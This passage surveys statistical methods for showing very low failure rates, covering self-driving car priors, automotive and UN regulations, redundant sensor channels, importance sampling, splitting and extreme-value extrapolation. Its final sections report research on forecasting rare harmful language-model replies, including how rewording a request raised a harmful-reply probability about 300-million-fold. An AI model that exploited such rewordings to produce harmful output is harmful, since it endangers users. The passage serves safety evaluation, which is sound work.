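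With the same 90% belief, a single death raises the mileage the theorem requires for parity from 69 million to about 1.6 billion. The worst case is now that a car that has met its goal is as safe as physically possible, with a death rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. A death would be almost impossible with such a car, so it counts heavily against the belief that the goal was met.

The method can also carry evidence over to a new software version or a new city. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles. If engineers are certain that the new version is no worse, all the old miles count and the new version needs none of its own. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million miles without a death. If they are 80% sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed. Zhao and colleagues explain that engineers started with a strong belief that the old version met the goal,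 but have only a weaker belief that the new one is no worse than the old.

They also suggest using the method to introduce cars gradually, by estimating at each stage how likely the fleet is to get through the next period without an accident, but they leave the details to future work. For example, given the same 90% belief, a fleet that has driven 10 million miles without a death has, even in the worst case, at least a 99.6% chance of driving the next million without one, and about a 97% chance for the next 10 million. At the human rate, those chances would be 98.9% and 90%. If the fleet drives those 10 million miles without a death, similar odds apply to the next 20 million. The company can therefore keep doubling its total mileage with about a 3% risk of a death each time, as long as updates don't make the cars worse.

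### Whether the prior does the work

An obvious objection is that the engineers had nearly reached the conclusion before the test began. In the main example, 69 million miles raise their confidence from 90% to 95%. Had they started at 95%, they would have needed no miles. Their initial belief is also very strong. Testing a goal of 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per mile directly would take about 27 billion miles, so the 90% has to come from something other than driving.

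Zhao and colleagues reply that any Bayesian assessment needs a prior, and that theirs adds no hidden optimism. Standard priors, such as treating every death rate as equally likely, bring in unjustified assumptions that have a large influence when there are few failures. Zhao and colleagues' method states the key belief as one number that critics can challenge. It also won't support any claim stricter than the goal, however far the fleet drives.

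The objection is weaker for self-driving cars than for flight-control software, where a feasible test adds little to the prior. An assessor who gives a car only a 10% chance of having met its goal can still reach 95% confidence in parity after 476 million miles without a death. At Waymo's pace, that takes a little over two years of driving.

The method saves the most miles when it starts from a strong prior, but a strong prior needs justification. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety system that contains no machine learning and can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers could check such a system by conventional means and look up how often similar systems, checked in the same way, later proved faulty. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that how to justify beliefs this strong still needs investigation. Until that question is settled, a company that claims parity after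 69 million miles is relying mostly on its engineers' opinion of the safety system.

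## Automotive rules: what they require in place of a billion hours

The main international rules for driverless cars don't require a manufacturer to drive any fixed distance before release. The manufacturer chooses an acceptable level of risk, argues that the car stays within it, and reports how its cars perform on the road. Of these rules, only the European Union's set a limit on deaths caused by the whole driving system, at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and manufacturers may use another measure instead.

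### What the industry standards set

Carmakers treat hardware and software separately, as aviation does. ISO 26262, the international standard for faults in a car's electronics, grades hazards from A to D, with D the strictest. The grade depends on the severity of the possible injuries, on exposure (how often the car is in a situation where the fault would matter) and on controllability (whether the driver or someone else could prevent the harm). For grade D, random hardware faults should cause the hazard less than once in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour. The target for grades B and C is 10⁻⁷ per hour, and grade A has none. The standard sets no target failure rate for software, but developers must follow design and testing methods that become stricter with the grade.

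A network that fails to detect a pedestrian in low sun has no fault in this sense, because the camera and the computer are working as designed. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such harm. Manufacturers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and derive a validation target from it. The target is the amount of evidence needed to show that the criterion is met, such as a number of hours without a dangerous error. The standard describes how to derive these values but leaves manufacturers to choose and justify them.

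ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts both standards to machine learning. Developers write safety requirements for the network, control how they collect and use data, and argue from the results that the remaining risk is acceptable. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, covers the autonomous vehicle as a whole. It requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough for its intended use. Neither document sets a failure rate that every product must meet.

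### Europe's indicative figure

The EU approves driverless vehicles under Commission Implementing Regulation 2022/1426. Manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria, taking into account accident data, the performance of competent and careful human drivers, and the state of the technology. A footnote gives 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion for bringing a system to market, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. A manufacturer may use another measure if it can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

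By the rule of three, showing a rate of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour directly takes 30 million hours without a death. For most types of driverless vehicle, the EU also limits registrations to 1,500 per type per year. If a manufacturer registered all 1,500 evenly through each year and each vehicle ran for 3,000 hours a year, the fleet would need a little under four years to reach 30 million hours, so direct evidence for the criterion would arrive long after approval.

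The European Commission has since lifted the limit for cars that park themselves. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) caps their speed at 30 km/h and requires them to avoid all collisions with people and obstacles in their path. It adds test scenarios, such as an object placed just behind a curve or at the bottom of a ramp, but sets no new failure rate.

The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) points out that the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregate accident data, which include drunk and reckless drivers, although the regulation tells manufacturers to consider careful drivers where data exist. If careful drivers caused half as many deaths per hour, the criterion would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ and the test would double to 60 million hours. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers tighten their criteria over time, because the public may tolerate fewer crashes from automated cars.

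The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) had a more basic objection to the draft regulation. It wanted authorities, not manufacturers, to decide what level of safety is acceptable. An approval authority reviews the manufacturer's reasoning and can run its own tests, but two companies could still get approval with different criteria, and a buyer or pedestrian would have no simple way to compare them.

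The regulation is much more exact about individual manoeuvres. When another vehicle cuts in, the automated car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact is more than

v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ/2.

Here v is the car's closing speed on the other vehicle, β is the car's maximum braking deceleration (6 metres per second squared for most vehicles), ρ is the 0.1 seconds before braking starts, and τ is the 0.3 seconds braking takes to reach full force. At a closing speed of 60 km/h, or 16.7 metres per second, the limit is 1.39 + 0.10 + 0.15 = 1.64 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it cut in.

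Testers can check compliance with such a rule on a test track in a day. But 20 successful runs would show, at 95% confidence, only that the car fails less than 14% of the time under those conditions. Track tests can identify a car that can't perform the manoeuvre at all, but they provide very little information about how often a capable car will fail to notice the other vehicle.

### From accepted harm to test hours

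Most dangerous errors don't kill anyone, so a manufacturer can test for the errors instead of the deaths. To calculate the rate of harm from the error rate, it also needs the probability that an error leads to harm.

Suppose a driverless car sometimes brakes hard on a motorway for an obstacle that isn't there. The manufacturer allots this hazard a tenth of the EU figure, or 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. False braking is fatal only if another vehicle is close behind, its driver fails to react in time, and the collision kills someone. If those probabilities are 10%, 5% and 2%, each given the one before, then

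tolerable rate of false braking = 10⁻⁸ ÷ (0.1 × 0.05 × 0.02) = 10⁻⁴ per hour.

The car is allowed to brake falsely at most once in 10,000 hours, and 30,000 hours without false braking would show at 95% confidence that it meets this limit. The table gives the test length for each event the manufacturer could count, and how long the test would take with a hundred cars that each drive 3,000 hours a year.

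| Event counted | Tolerable rate per hour | Hours without one | Time for a hundred cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death caused by false braking | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 1,000 years |
| Collision caused by false braking | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 6 million | 20 years |
| False braking with a vehicle close behind | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 1 year |
| Any false braking | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 5 weeks |

Exposure shortens the test tenfold, controllability twentyfold and severity fiftyfold. Together they replace a thousand years of driving with five weeks.

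Each factor needs its own evidence, but comparatively little. If 59 drivers on a test track all avoid a car that brakes suddenly in front of them, that supports the 5% figure at 95% confidence. Traffic recordings and crash records can provide evidence for the other two. If each of the four quantities is known at 95% confidence, the manufacturer can guarantee only 80% confidence in the result. Raising that to 95% takes about 44,000 hours of driving and 86 drivers.

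A bigger problem is that the probabilities must hold when the car makes the error. If the shadows of bridges near busy junctions trigger false braking, a vehicle may be close behind 40% of the time instead of 10%. Drivers in a trial also expect something to happen. If a quarter of ordinary drivers would fail to react in time, the true risk is higher by another factor of five, and the test should have lasted 600,000 hours.

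The method also helps much less with other errors. Suppose the car fails to see a pedestrian in its path, the pedestrian jumps clear half the time, and a fifth of the collisions are fatal. One error in ten then causes a death, so the tolerable error rate is 10⁻⁷ per hour and the test takes 30 million hours. A driver who caught 99 of every 100 such errors would shorten the test by a factor of a hundred, to 300,000 hours, but a driverless car has nobody to catch them.

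Missed pedestrians are also harder to count than false braking, because nothing happens when the car overlooks someone who then steps back. Testers need another sensor, or people who check the recordings, to find out who was there.

### Two channels that each see the whole road

Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, wants to shorten the test by building two perception systems, each meant to support driving on its own. One uses only cameras, and the other uses only radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light). If the car avoids any obstacle that either system reports, it misses an obstacle only when both systems do.

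Three of the company's researchers, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, gave the statistical argument in a 2017 paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They put the human rate at 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, which is higher than the American rate RAND used, and argued that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Testing a single system to 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour would take on the order of a billion hours, or 30 billion miles. They concluded that if the car used separate systems whose errors were nearly independent, about 10⁵ examples would be enough to test each one.

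Their condition for near-independence is

P(both fail) ≤ c × P(first fails) × P(second fails),

where c is a modest constant. Full independence means c = 1. If both channels have the same error rate p, the target is met when c × p² is no larger than the permitted rate. The hours below are for a zero-failure test at 95% confidence.

| Target per hour | One system | Each channel, c = 1 | Each channel, c = 100 |
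|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 9,500 | 95,000 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 95,000 | 950,000 |

The test for each channel grows only with the square root of c, so even fairly strong dependence leaves a large saving. The difficulty is to show that c is small. Suppose that both channels make all their errors in a fraction f of the driving, such as heavy rain at night, and fail independently within it. Each channel's error rate there is p/f, so the joint rate over all driving is

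f × (p/f)² = p²/f,

which means that c = 1/f. If the bad conditions make up 1% of driving, c is 100. Two channels that had each passed the 95,000-hour test for 10⁻⁹ could then fail together at 10⁻⁷ per hour, which would use up the EU's whole allowance.

Cameras and lidar have different physical weaknesses, so multiplying their failure probabilities is easier to justify than it is for several programs written from one specification. Low sun blinds a camera but hardly affects radar. Still, the black car that the laser sensor missed in Motro and Ghosh's example would also be hard for a camera to see at night. As with the dirty taxiway sign, any condition that defeats both channels sets a minimum failure probability that better networks can't lower.

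As with separately written programs, measuring c directly takes as long as testing the whole system. If c is 10 and the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, each channel can have a failure rate of up to 10⁻⁵ per hour. The testers then need to see the radar and lidar catch 30,000 camera errors without a miss, and at that rate the camera takes 3 billion hours to produce that many.

The JRC accepts this kind of decomposition as one way to show that the remaining risk is low enough. Manufacturers must first establish from the system's architecture that the individual weaknesses occur somewhat independently. The JRC also recommends combining the numbers with qualitative arguments, which is sensible because the saving depends on an engineering judgement about how the sensors fail. The drawback of using both channels to catch misses is that the car would brake for false obstacles from either one.

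### Choosing test cases that resemble the road

Test hours support a claimed failure rate only if they resemble the driving that customers will do. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates how the test mix affects the result with a program that tells cats from dogs. The program is right on 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, so its accuracy is 94% on a test set of 900 cats and 100 dogs but 86% on one of 100 cats and 900 dogs. With the proportions found in Germany, about four cats to three dogs, its accuracy is 90.7%.

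Wiesbrock therefore builds a probability model of the operational design domain and draws test cases from it. The main example is a driverless train. The model represents a track as a series of segments, each with a length, a curvature and a direction. It also includes signals, weather, road crossings and other traffic. Engineers specify how common each value is and how the values depend on one another, for instance that warm weather is more likely in summer. An algorithm then calculates probabilities for the combinations, which are too many to enter by hand.

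This differs from the pairwise coverage in EASA's guidance, where rare and common combinations can get equal attention. Wiesbrock reports that in earlier experiments even a rough probability model gave better estimates than combinatorial testing. The JRC likewise wants manufacturers who sample scenarios in simulation to weight them by how often they occur.

However, a model of the domain doesn't reduce the number of cases needed for a given failure rate, and the model's errors matter more as the target gets stricter. Suppose the car fails in half of all cases with fog and oncoming glare, and these make up one case in 10,000. If the model treats them as ten times rarer than they are, the test will estimate their contribution to the failure rate at 5 × 10⁻⁶ when it is really 5 × 10⁻⁵. That error is small compared with a target of one in a thousand, but it is 45 times a target of one in a million.

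The categories also have to be fine enough. Wiesbrock says to keep dividing them until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one, but concedes that this is hardly possible to do systematically with realistic resources.

Herd and colleagues, whose method estimates a detector's reliability separately in each situation, also keep track of how little is known about the rarer ones. In their scheme, with equal starting weight on safe and unsafe, the estimated failure probability after n observations is

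(failures + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

Suppose a detector has handled 100,000 images without a failure, but only 50 of them came from rainy, windy nights. Pooling all the images gives an estimated failure probability of about 1 in 100,000. The estimate for rainy, windy nights alone is 1 in 52, so engineers can see that they need more data there. But splitting the same images into eight situations, and weighting each situation's estimate by how often it occurs, raises the overall estimate to about 8 in 100,000.

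The car's system may also be unable to tell which situation it is in. Herd and colleagues then divide each observation among the possibilities, so an image that is 70% likely to show rain adds 0.7 of a success to the record for rain. Small errors in these probabilities can add up. If the system wrongly gives each of 100,000 dry daytime images a 1% chance of showing a rainy, windy night, it adds 1,000 successes to the record for that rarer situation. The estimated failure probability there falls from 1 in 52 to about 1 in 1,050, even though none of the added images shows rain.

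Herd and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with known failure rates and on a current object detector trained on road images. They report that it revealed weak spots and gaps in the data that a pooled estimate hid. So far they have applied it only to single components. They argue that complete statistical evidence for an entire driving system is usually neither available nor required, and that manufacturers combine statistical evidence for some parts with reasoning about the rest.

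### The United Nations rules

The newest international rules take the same mixed approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, in two parallel texts. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

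Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The technical regulation has no direct force in any country until that country adopts it, and according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the United States almost certainly won't copy it into law.

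Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, submit a safety case, show that their simulators are credible, and monitor their cars in service. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. In GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), which reproduces the forum's records, Japan's representative explains that the rules rely more on these elements than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Sidley found no quantitative performance requirements in the draft. Under one clause, the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". No amount of driving could demonstrate this, because a collision-free record only gives an upper limit on the collision rate.

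Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US road safety regulator that comparison with a hypothetical careful driver is not enough without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases so that manufacturers don't approve themselves. The first criticism is hard to answer from the draft, because two manufacturers could both claim to match a careful driver, one after comparing deaths over 30 million hours and the other braking distances in a few hundred simulated scenes.

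Official guidance may narrow that gap, but the signs are mixed. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a European proposal from April that encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of people in their trials. A second proposal from the same day, also published by GlobalAutoRegs, removed the references to statistical methods for choosing the sample size in tests of how the system responds when it has to fall back to a safe state.

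### A looser target, and evidence after release

The EU's figure of 10⁻⁷ covers all hazards together, as the robotaxi death rates do, so it is more comparable to the British figure of 10⁻⁷ for all of an aircraft's systems than to aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ for a single failure condition. If a carmaker divides the EU figure equally among ten hazards, each gets 10⁻⁸, which is ten times the single-failure limit rather than a hundred times.

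Another advantage of cars is that they can usually stop. Under the EU regulation, a car that detects a serious failure or reaches the limits of its operating conditions must stop in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At that limit, stopping from 50 km/h takes about 24 metres. An aircraft in the same situation still has to fly to a runway, so its backup must work for much longer.

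The human benchmark makes it easier to justify releasing a car before the direct evidence is complete, and regulators then rely on monitoring to correct mistakes. Suppose 1,500 approved cars drive a total of 4.5 million hours a year, and their true death rate is 10⁻⁶ per hour, ten times the EU criterion. They would kill an average of 4.5 people a year, while the criterion allows 0.45. Three deaths within a year would be enough to reject with 95% confidence the manufacturer's claim that the cars meet the criterion. At that rate, the third death would come after about eight months on average.

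Monitoring of this kind can limit the damage from a bad approval, but it would rely on deaths during those months as evidence. Counting collisions and near misses would give an earlier warning. The EU regulation requires cars to record emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions and system failures, together with the software version in use, so analysts can separate a new release's record from those of older ones. Manufacturers can also replay recorded drives with new software, which the JRC accepts as a way to estimate collision rates. However, other road users in a recording can't react to what the new software does differently.

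Regulators can't turn any of these counts into a rate without knowing how far the cars have driven. Consumer Reports asked for any American reporting rule to include mileage, because without it, 20 collisions in a million miles would look the same as 20 in a hundred million.

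## Accelerated simulation and extrapolation to rarer failures

A simulator lets developers choose the traffic a car meets, so they don't have to wait for dangerous situations to arise by chance. If they correctly adjust for this choice, they can estimate a very low crash rate from far fewer than 1/δ runs. Developers can also extrapolate from the errors in ordinary tests to larger, unseen errors. Either approach can produce an estimate near one in a billion from a feasible amount of data, but only by adding an assumption that distribution-free calibration doesn't need.

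### Making danger common

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023) is the best-known demonstration for cars. Feng and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles around a test car to make dangerous moves at critical moments. Most driving is uneventful and teaches these vehicles nothing, so the team removed it from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while its software reacted to the simulated traffic. This method was 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing the car in normal traffic.

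In plain simulation, dangerous situations are only as common as they are on real roads. If a run ends in a crash with probability P, then N runs produce about NP crashes, and the count typically varies by √(NP). The relative error of the estimated crash rate is therefore about

1 ÷ √(NP).

Measuring a failure rate with an error of 10% requires 100 expected failures (NP = 100), so a rate of 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹¹ runs. A zero-failure test needs only three billion runs because it sets an upper limit on the rate without measuring it. At one second per run, 10¹¹ runs would take a thousand processors more than three years. If Feng's savings held for such a rare crash, the same processors would need between 17 minutes and 28 hours.

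Crashes in deliberately dangerous traffic are far too frequent, so the testers have to correct for that. Statisticians call the method importance sampling. Let p(x) be the probability of traffic situation x on real roads, q(x) its probability in the staged tests, and f(x) equal to 1 if the car crashes and 0 if it doesn't. Then

P(crash) = Σ p(x) · f(x) = Σ q(x) · [p(x) ÷ q(x)] · f(x).

The second sum averages over the staged tests, weighting each crash by p(x)/q(x). If the testers make a situation a thousand times more common than it is on the road, each crash in that situation counts as a thousandth of a crash.

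For example, suppose that one encounter in a million is a very tight cut-in, and that the car crashes in one in 1,000 of these. The crash rate is then 10⁻⁹ per encounter. The testers stage a tight cut-in in half of their runs, which gives each crash a weight of 10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.5, or 2 × 10⁻⁶. After 200,000 runs they will have seen about 100 crashes, and their estimate is

100 × (2 × 10⁻⁶) ÷ 200,000 = 10⁻⁹.

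The relative error is again about 10%, but the test took 500,000 times fewer runs.

### Failures that nobody staged

The calculation assumes that tight cut-ins cause all the crashes. Suppose the car also crashes whenever a mattress falls off the truck in front, which happens in one encounter in 100 million. The true crash rate is then 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. The testers' 100,000 ordinary runs have only a 0.1% chance of including a mattress, so they will almost certainly report a rate of 10⁻⁹ with a 10% error, although the true rate is 11 times higher. If a mattress does appear, the crash has a weight of 2 and raises the estimate to 10⁻⁵, about 900 times too high. These rare overestimates make the estimate correct on average, even though almost every test gives a rate that is far too low.

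*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage. Importance sampling therefore assumes that the staged tests make every important kind of failure common enough to observe.

Better statistics can't remove that assumption. The probabilities in q must add up to 1, so making some situations more common makes others rarer. In the example, ordinary traffic makes up only half the runs. If an unknown failure could be anywhere in that traffic, ruling out a rate of 10⁻⁹ at 95% confidence would take six billion runs without a crash, twice as many as plain simulation. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an estimator with a guarantee for a finite number of samples, but such a guarantee can save runs only if the testers know something about where the failures are.

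Developers can also stage dangerous situations in simulation just to find faults. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two methods for doing this to a commercial self-driving truck system. Earlier work had tried them only on simpler research software. In the simulated scenario, a vehicle merged into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of its position. The methods found failures where plain simulation had found none.

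A list of failures is useful for repairs, but it gives little information about how often they occur. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of test scenarios in which only four were distinct and 48 others repeated them with changes that were irrelevant to the car's driving. It also warns that making the surrounding vehicles behave in extreme ways can create situations that the car under test could never have handled. Importance sampling deals with such cases properly if the traffic model is right, because it gives almost no weight to almost impossible manoeuvres.

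### Reaching a rare event in steps

Testers who don't know which situations to stage can let the simulator approach a crash gradually. They might define three levels: another vehicle comes within two metres, it comes within half a metre, and the vehicles touch. If one run in 1,000 reaches the first level, one in 1,000 of those reaches the second, and one in 1,000 of those ends in contact, then

P(crash) = 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹.

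In this method, called splitting, the testers save the state of each run that reaches the first level, restart many copies from those states with new random events, and repeat this at the next level. Each step then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. The errors of the three steps combine, so a 10% error overall requires about 300 successes at each step. That takes 300,000 runs per step and 900,000 in total, compared with 10¹¹ in plain simulation.

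Splitting assumes that the saved states represent all the important ways of getting from one level to the next. Suppose one in 1,000 of the runs that reach the first level has a faulty radar, and 1% of those end in a crash. The faulty radar then causes ten times as many crashes as everything else, and the true rate is 1.1 × 10⁻⁸. If the testers save 100 states, there is a 90% chance that none has the fault. In that case, the estimate will stay near 10⁻⁹ however many copies they run, unless later random events can introduce the fault.

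A review of industrial practice, *From Research to Practice* (2026), recommends a version of splitting for driving systems whose inner workings the tester can't see. The practitioners it consulted already used similar techniques but named the large number of variables in a traffic scenario as a key limitation. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling and reports accurate results for failure probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵, which is still 10,000 times higher than one in a billion.

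### A failure rate inside the simulator

Even a perfect estimate gives only the failure rate in the simulated world, under its traffic model. Suppose the simulated rate is 10⁻⁹, but in one encounter in a million the simulator shows the car stopping safely when a real car would skid on wet paint and crash. The real failure rate is then about 10⁻⁶, a thousand times the claimed one. In general,

P(real failure) ≤ P(simulated failure) + P(simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome).

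Faster sampling helps only with the first term. To show that the second term is below 10⁻⁹, the developers would have to compare about three billion real encounters with their simulated versions and find no such error. This takes as much real data as a direct test.

The traffic model is easier to check because dangerous situations are more common than crashes. If tight cut-ins happen ten times as often as the model assumes, the crashes they cause are also ten times as frequent. But a fleet that records 100 million encounters can measure the rate of a one-in-a-million event to within about 10%. Crashes also occur in one in a thousand tight cut-ins, which is often enough to check on a test track. This part of a 10⁻⁹ claim can therefore be tested against data, while the claim that nothing else causes crashes still depends on the simulator and the engineers' judgement.

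Durand and colleagues used a related method for their runway detector. Their algorithm chooses informative test conditions in simulation and fits a model that takes little compute to run and predicts which conditions will make the detector fail. To illustrate the method, they varied only the glide slope and the distance to the runway and stopped after 33 rounds. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³, well above the target of 10⁻⁴ per approach. One remedy they suggest is to switch the detector on only within two nautical miles of the runway.

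This estimate assumes that the fitted model is accurate between the tested points and that the operating conditions have the stated probabilities. The assumed glide slopes average 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.3, so about one approach in 8,000 is steeper than 4.1 degrees. If the real standard deviation were 0.4, such approaches would be 24 times as common. Durand and colleagues say developers should validate any simulator with flight tests, and suggest flying the conditions the algorithm chose.

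### Extrapolating from observed errors

Developers who have only a calibration set can still try to estimate how quickly large errors become rare. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, supplies a formula. Under mild conditions, errors above a high threshold u approximately follow the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(error > y) ≈ P(error > u) × [1 + ξ(y − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ).

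Here σ sets the scale of the errors and ξ sets the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, the bracket becomes an exponential, e^(−(y−u)/σ). A positive ξ makes very large errors more likely, and a negative ξ gives the errors a maximum size.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to a runway in 5,000 independent test images. Fifty of its errors exceed 20 metres, by an average of 5 metres. An exponential tail with σ = 5 matches that average, as does a heavier tail with ξ = 0.2 and σ = 4.

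| | Exponential tail | Heavier tail |
|---|---|---|
| Expected errors above 25 metres in 5,000 images | 18 | 16 |
| Expected errors above 30 metres | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Expected errors above 40 metres | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Probability of an error above 100 metres | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Bound needed for a miss rate of 10⁻⁹ | 101 metres | 502 metres |

Fifty large errors are too few to tell the two tails apart, but their probabilities for errors above 100 metres differ by a factor of nearly 3,000. If the first tail were correct, the developers could promise one miss in a billion with a bound of about 100 metres, but that promise would be badly wrong under the second.

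With a million images, about 10,000 errors would be above the threshold, and the standard error of ξ would fall from about 0.15 to 0.01. If ξ were at most 0.02, the probability of an error above 100 metres would be at most about seven times the exponential figure. A million images is far fewer than three billion, but using so few assumes that one curve describes the whole tail. If low sun caused 500-metre errors in one image in ten million, a million images would probably contain none of them. The true probability of an error above 100 metres would then be at least 10⁻⁷, regardless of the curve fitted to the observed errors.

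### Extreme conformal prediction

Pasche, Lam and Engelke (2025), in *Extreme Conformal Prediction*, use this formula where the rank rule returns an infinite bound. They fit the formula to the largest calibration scores and estimate the score that a new case should exceed with probability δ/2. Because the fitted curve may be wrong, they calculate a confidence interval for that score, which may fail with probability δ/2, and use its upper end as the bound. The two probabilities add up to δ, so a new case should exceed the bound with probability at most δ.

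They tested the method on simulated data, with 1,000 to 10,000 calibration cases and miss rates from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. A curve fitted without the safety margin often gave too low a bound. With the most cautious kind of interval, the bounds achieved the target average coverage in nearly every setting, falling slightly short only at 10⁻⁵ when they were built on a trained neural network's predictions. In the hardest setting, with only 1,000 cases for a miss rate of 10⁻⁵, calculating that interval caused numerical problems in 85% of trials.

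Pasche and colleagues also forecast the flow of the river Aare in Bern, using ten years of daily data for calibration and the next 38 for testing. At a miss rate of 10⁻⁴, they expected only 1.4 misses in those 38 years. Even if there were none, they could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 2 × 10⁻⁴, assuming the days were independent. They left out the data after 1999 because the river's behaviour had changed too much, which shows that a tail fitted to past data may not describe the future.

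At 10⁻⁹, the method would need a confidence interval that is wrong at most once in two billion calibration sets. The usual methods for calculating such intervals are approximate, and nobody can test them at that level by experiment without assuming the shape of the tail. Pasche and colleagues acknowledge that their method lacks the finite-sample guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction, which no extrapolation can have without further assumptions.

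### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Language model developers have a similar problem, because they test a model on thousands of requests and then release it to users who send billions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the riskiest request in a large deployment from a small test. For each test request, they estimate the probability p that the model responds in a particular harmful way. This gives them useful information even if no harmful response appears in the test. They then convert p into a score,

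ψ = −log(−log p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare each one is. If the points lie near a straight line, they extend it to rarer requests. The forecast assumes that the line stays straight and that future requests come from the same source as the test requests.

Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over up to three orders of magnitude, from as few as 100 requests to as many as 90,000. For requests about making dangerous chemical and biological substances, the forecast of the highest p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 requests to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, that share rose to 86%. But the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method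 that assumed the scores followed a bell curve.

A later test on real users' requests produced less accurate forecasts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) took requests marked as toxic in a public collection of chats and forecast the highest probability, across requests, that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one of the worse cases, they used 250 requests to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, and the forecast was about 60 times too low, even though the extrapolation covered less than one order of magnitude.

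Schwarzer and Niekum trace underestimates to two causes. The tail may be heavier than a straight line implies, or the deployment may contain a rare kind of request that the test set lacks. They propose training the model to make its tail easier to forecast. In a game where a model must never reveal a password, this reduced the squared forecast error on new requests by a factor of about 60. But the training needs a much larger set of requests than the later test, and it can't straighten the tail for a kind of request missing from the training set.

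Importance sampling can measure the risk of a single request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, make an unsafe copy of a model by adjusting its internal activations, the numbers it calculates while processing text. They sample replies from the copy and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from direct sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 replies, where direct sampling would usually find no harmful replies.

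Rewording the requests changed the results greatly. For one request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, the estimated probability of a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4 model was 5 × 10⁻¹². For the worst of 25 ordinary rewordings, it was 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. If one user in 1,000 chose that wording, the average risk would be at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, however safe the original wording was. The 5 × 10⁻¹² estimate is far too small to check with the 10,000 direct samples, so it relies on the unsafe copy producing every important kind of harmful reply.

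### Estimates from a model's internals

Some researchers hope that studying how a model calculates its answers can replace searching for failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested methods for estimating how often small language models predict a particular word or word fragment when given random text from eight specified distributions. They chose words and fragments with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model 65,536 times, and they obtained the true values by running it 4.3 billion times.

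One of their methods splits the model's final activations into two parts and pairs each first part with every second part, so 65,536 real runs give 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent, the same assumption that lets engineers multiply the failure probabilities of two sensors. The method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling over the input text.

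Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both approaches on the same models. Importance sampling often found no text that produced the rarest outputs, so it estimated their probability as zero. Pairing the activations tended to overestimate the probabilities. They applied splitting to the activations instead, which reduced the bias but made the errors vary more from one output to another. Their method assumes a particular probability distribution for the activations, and it may reach combinations that no real text could produce. They describe the results as diagnostic evidence, not certification.

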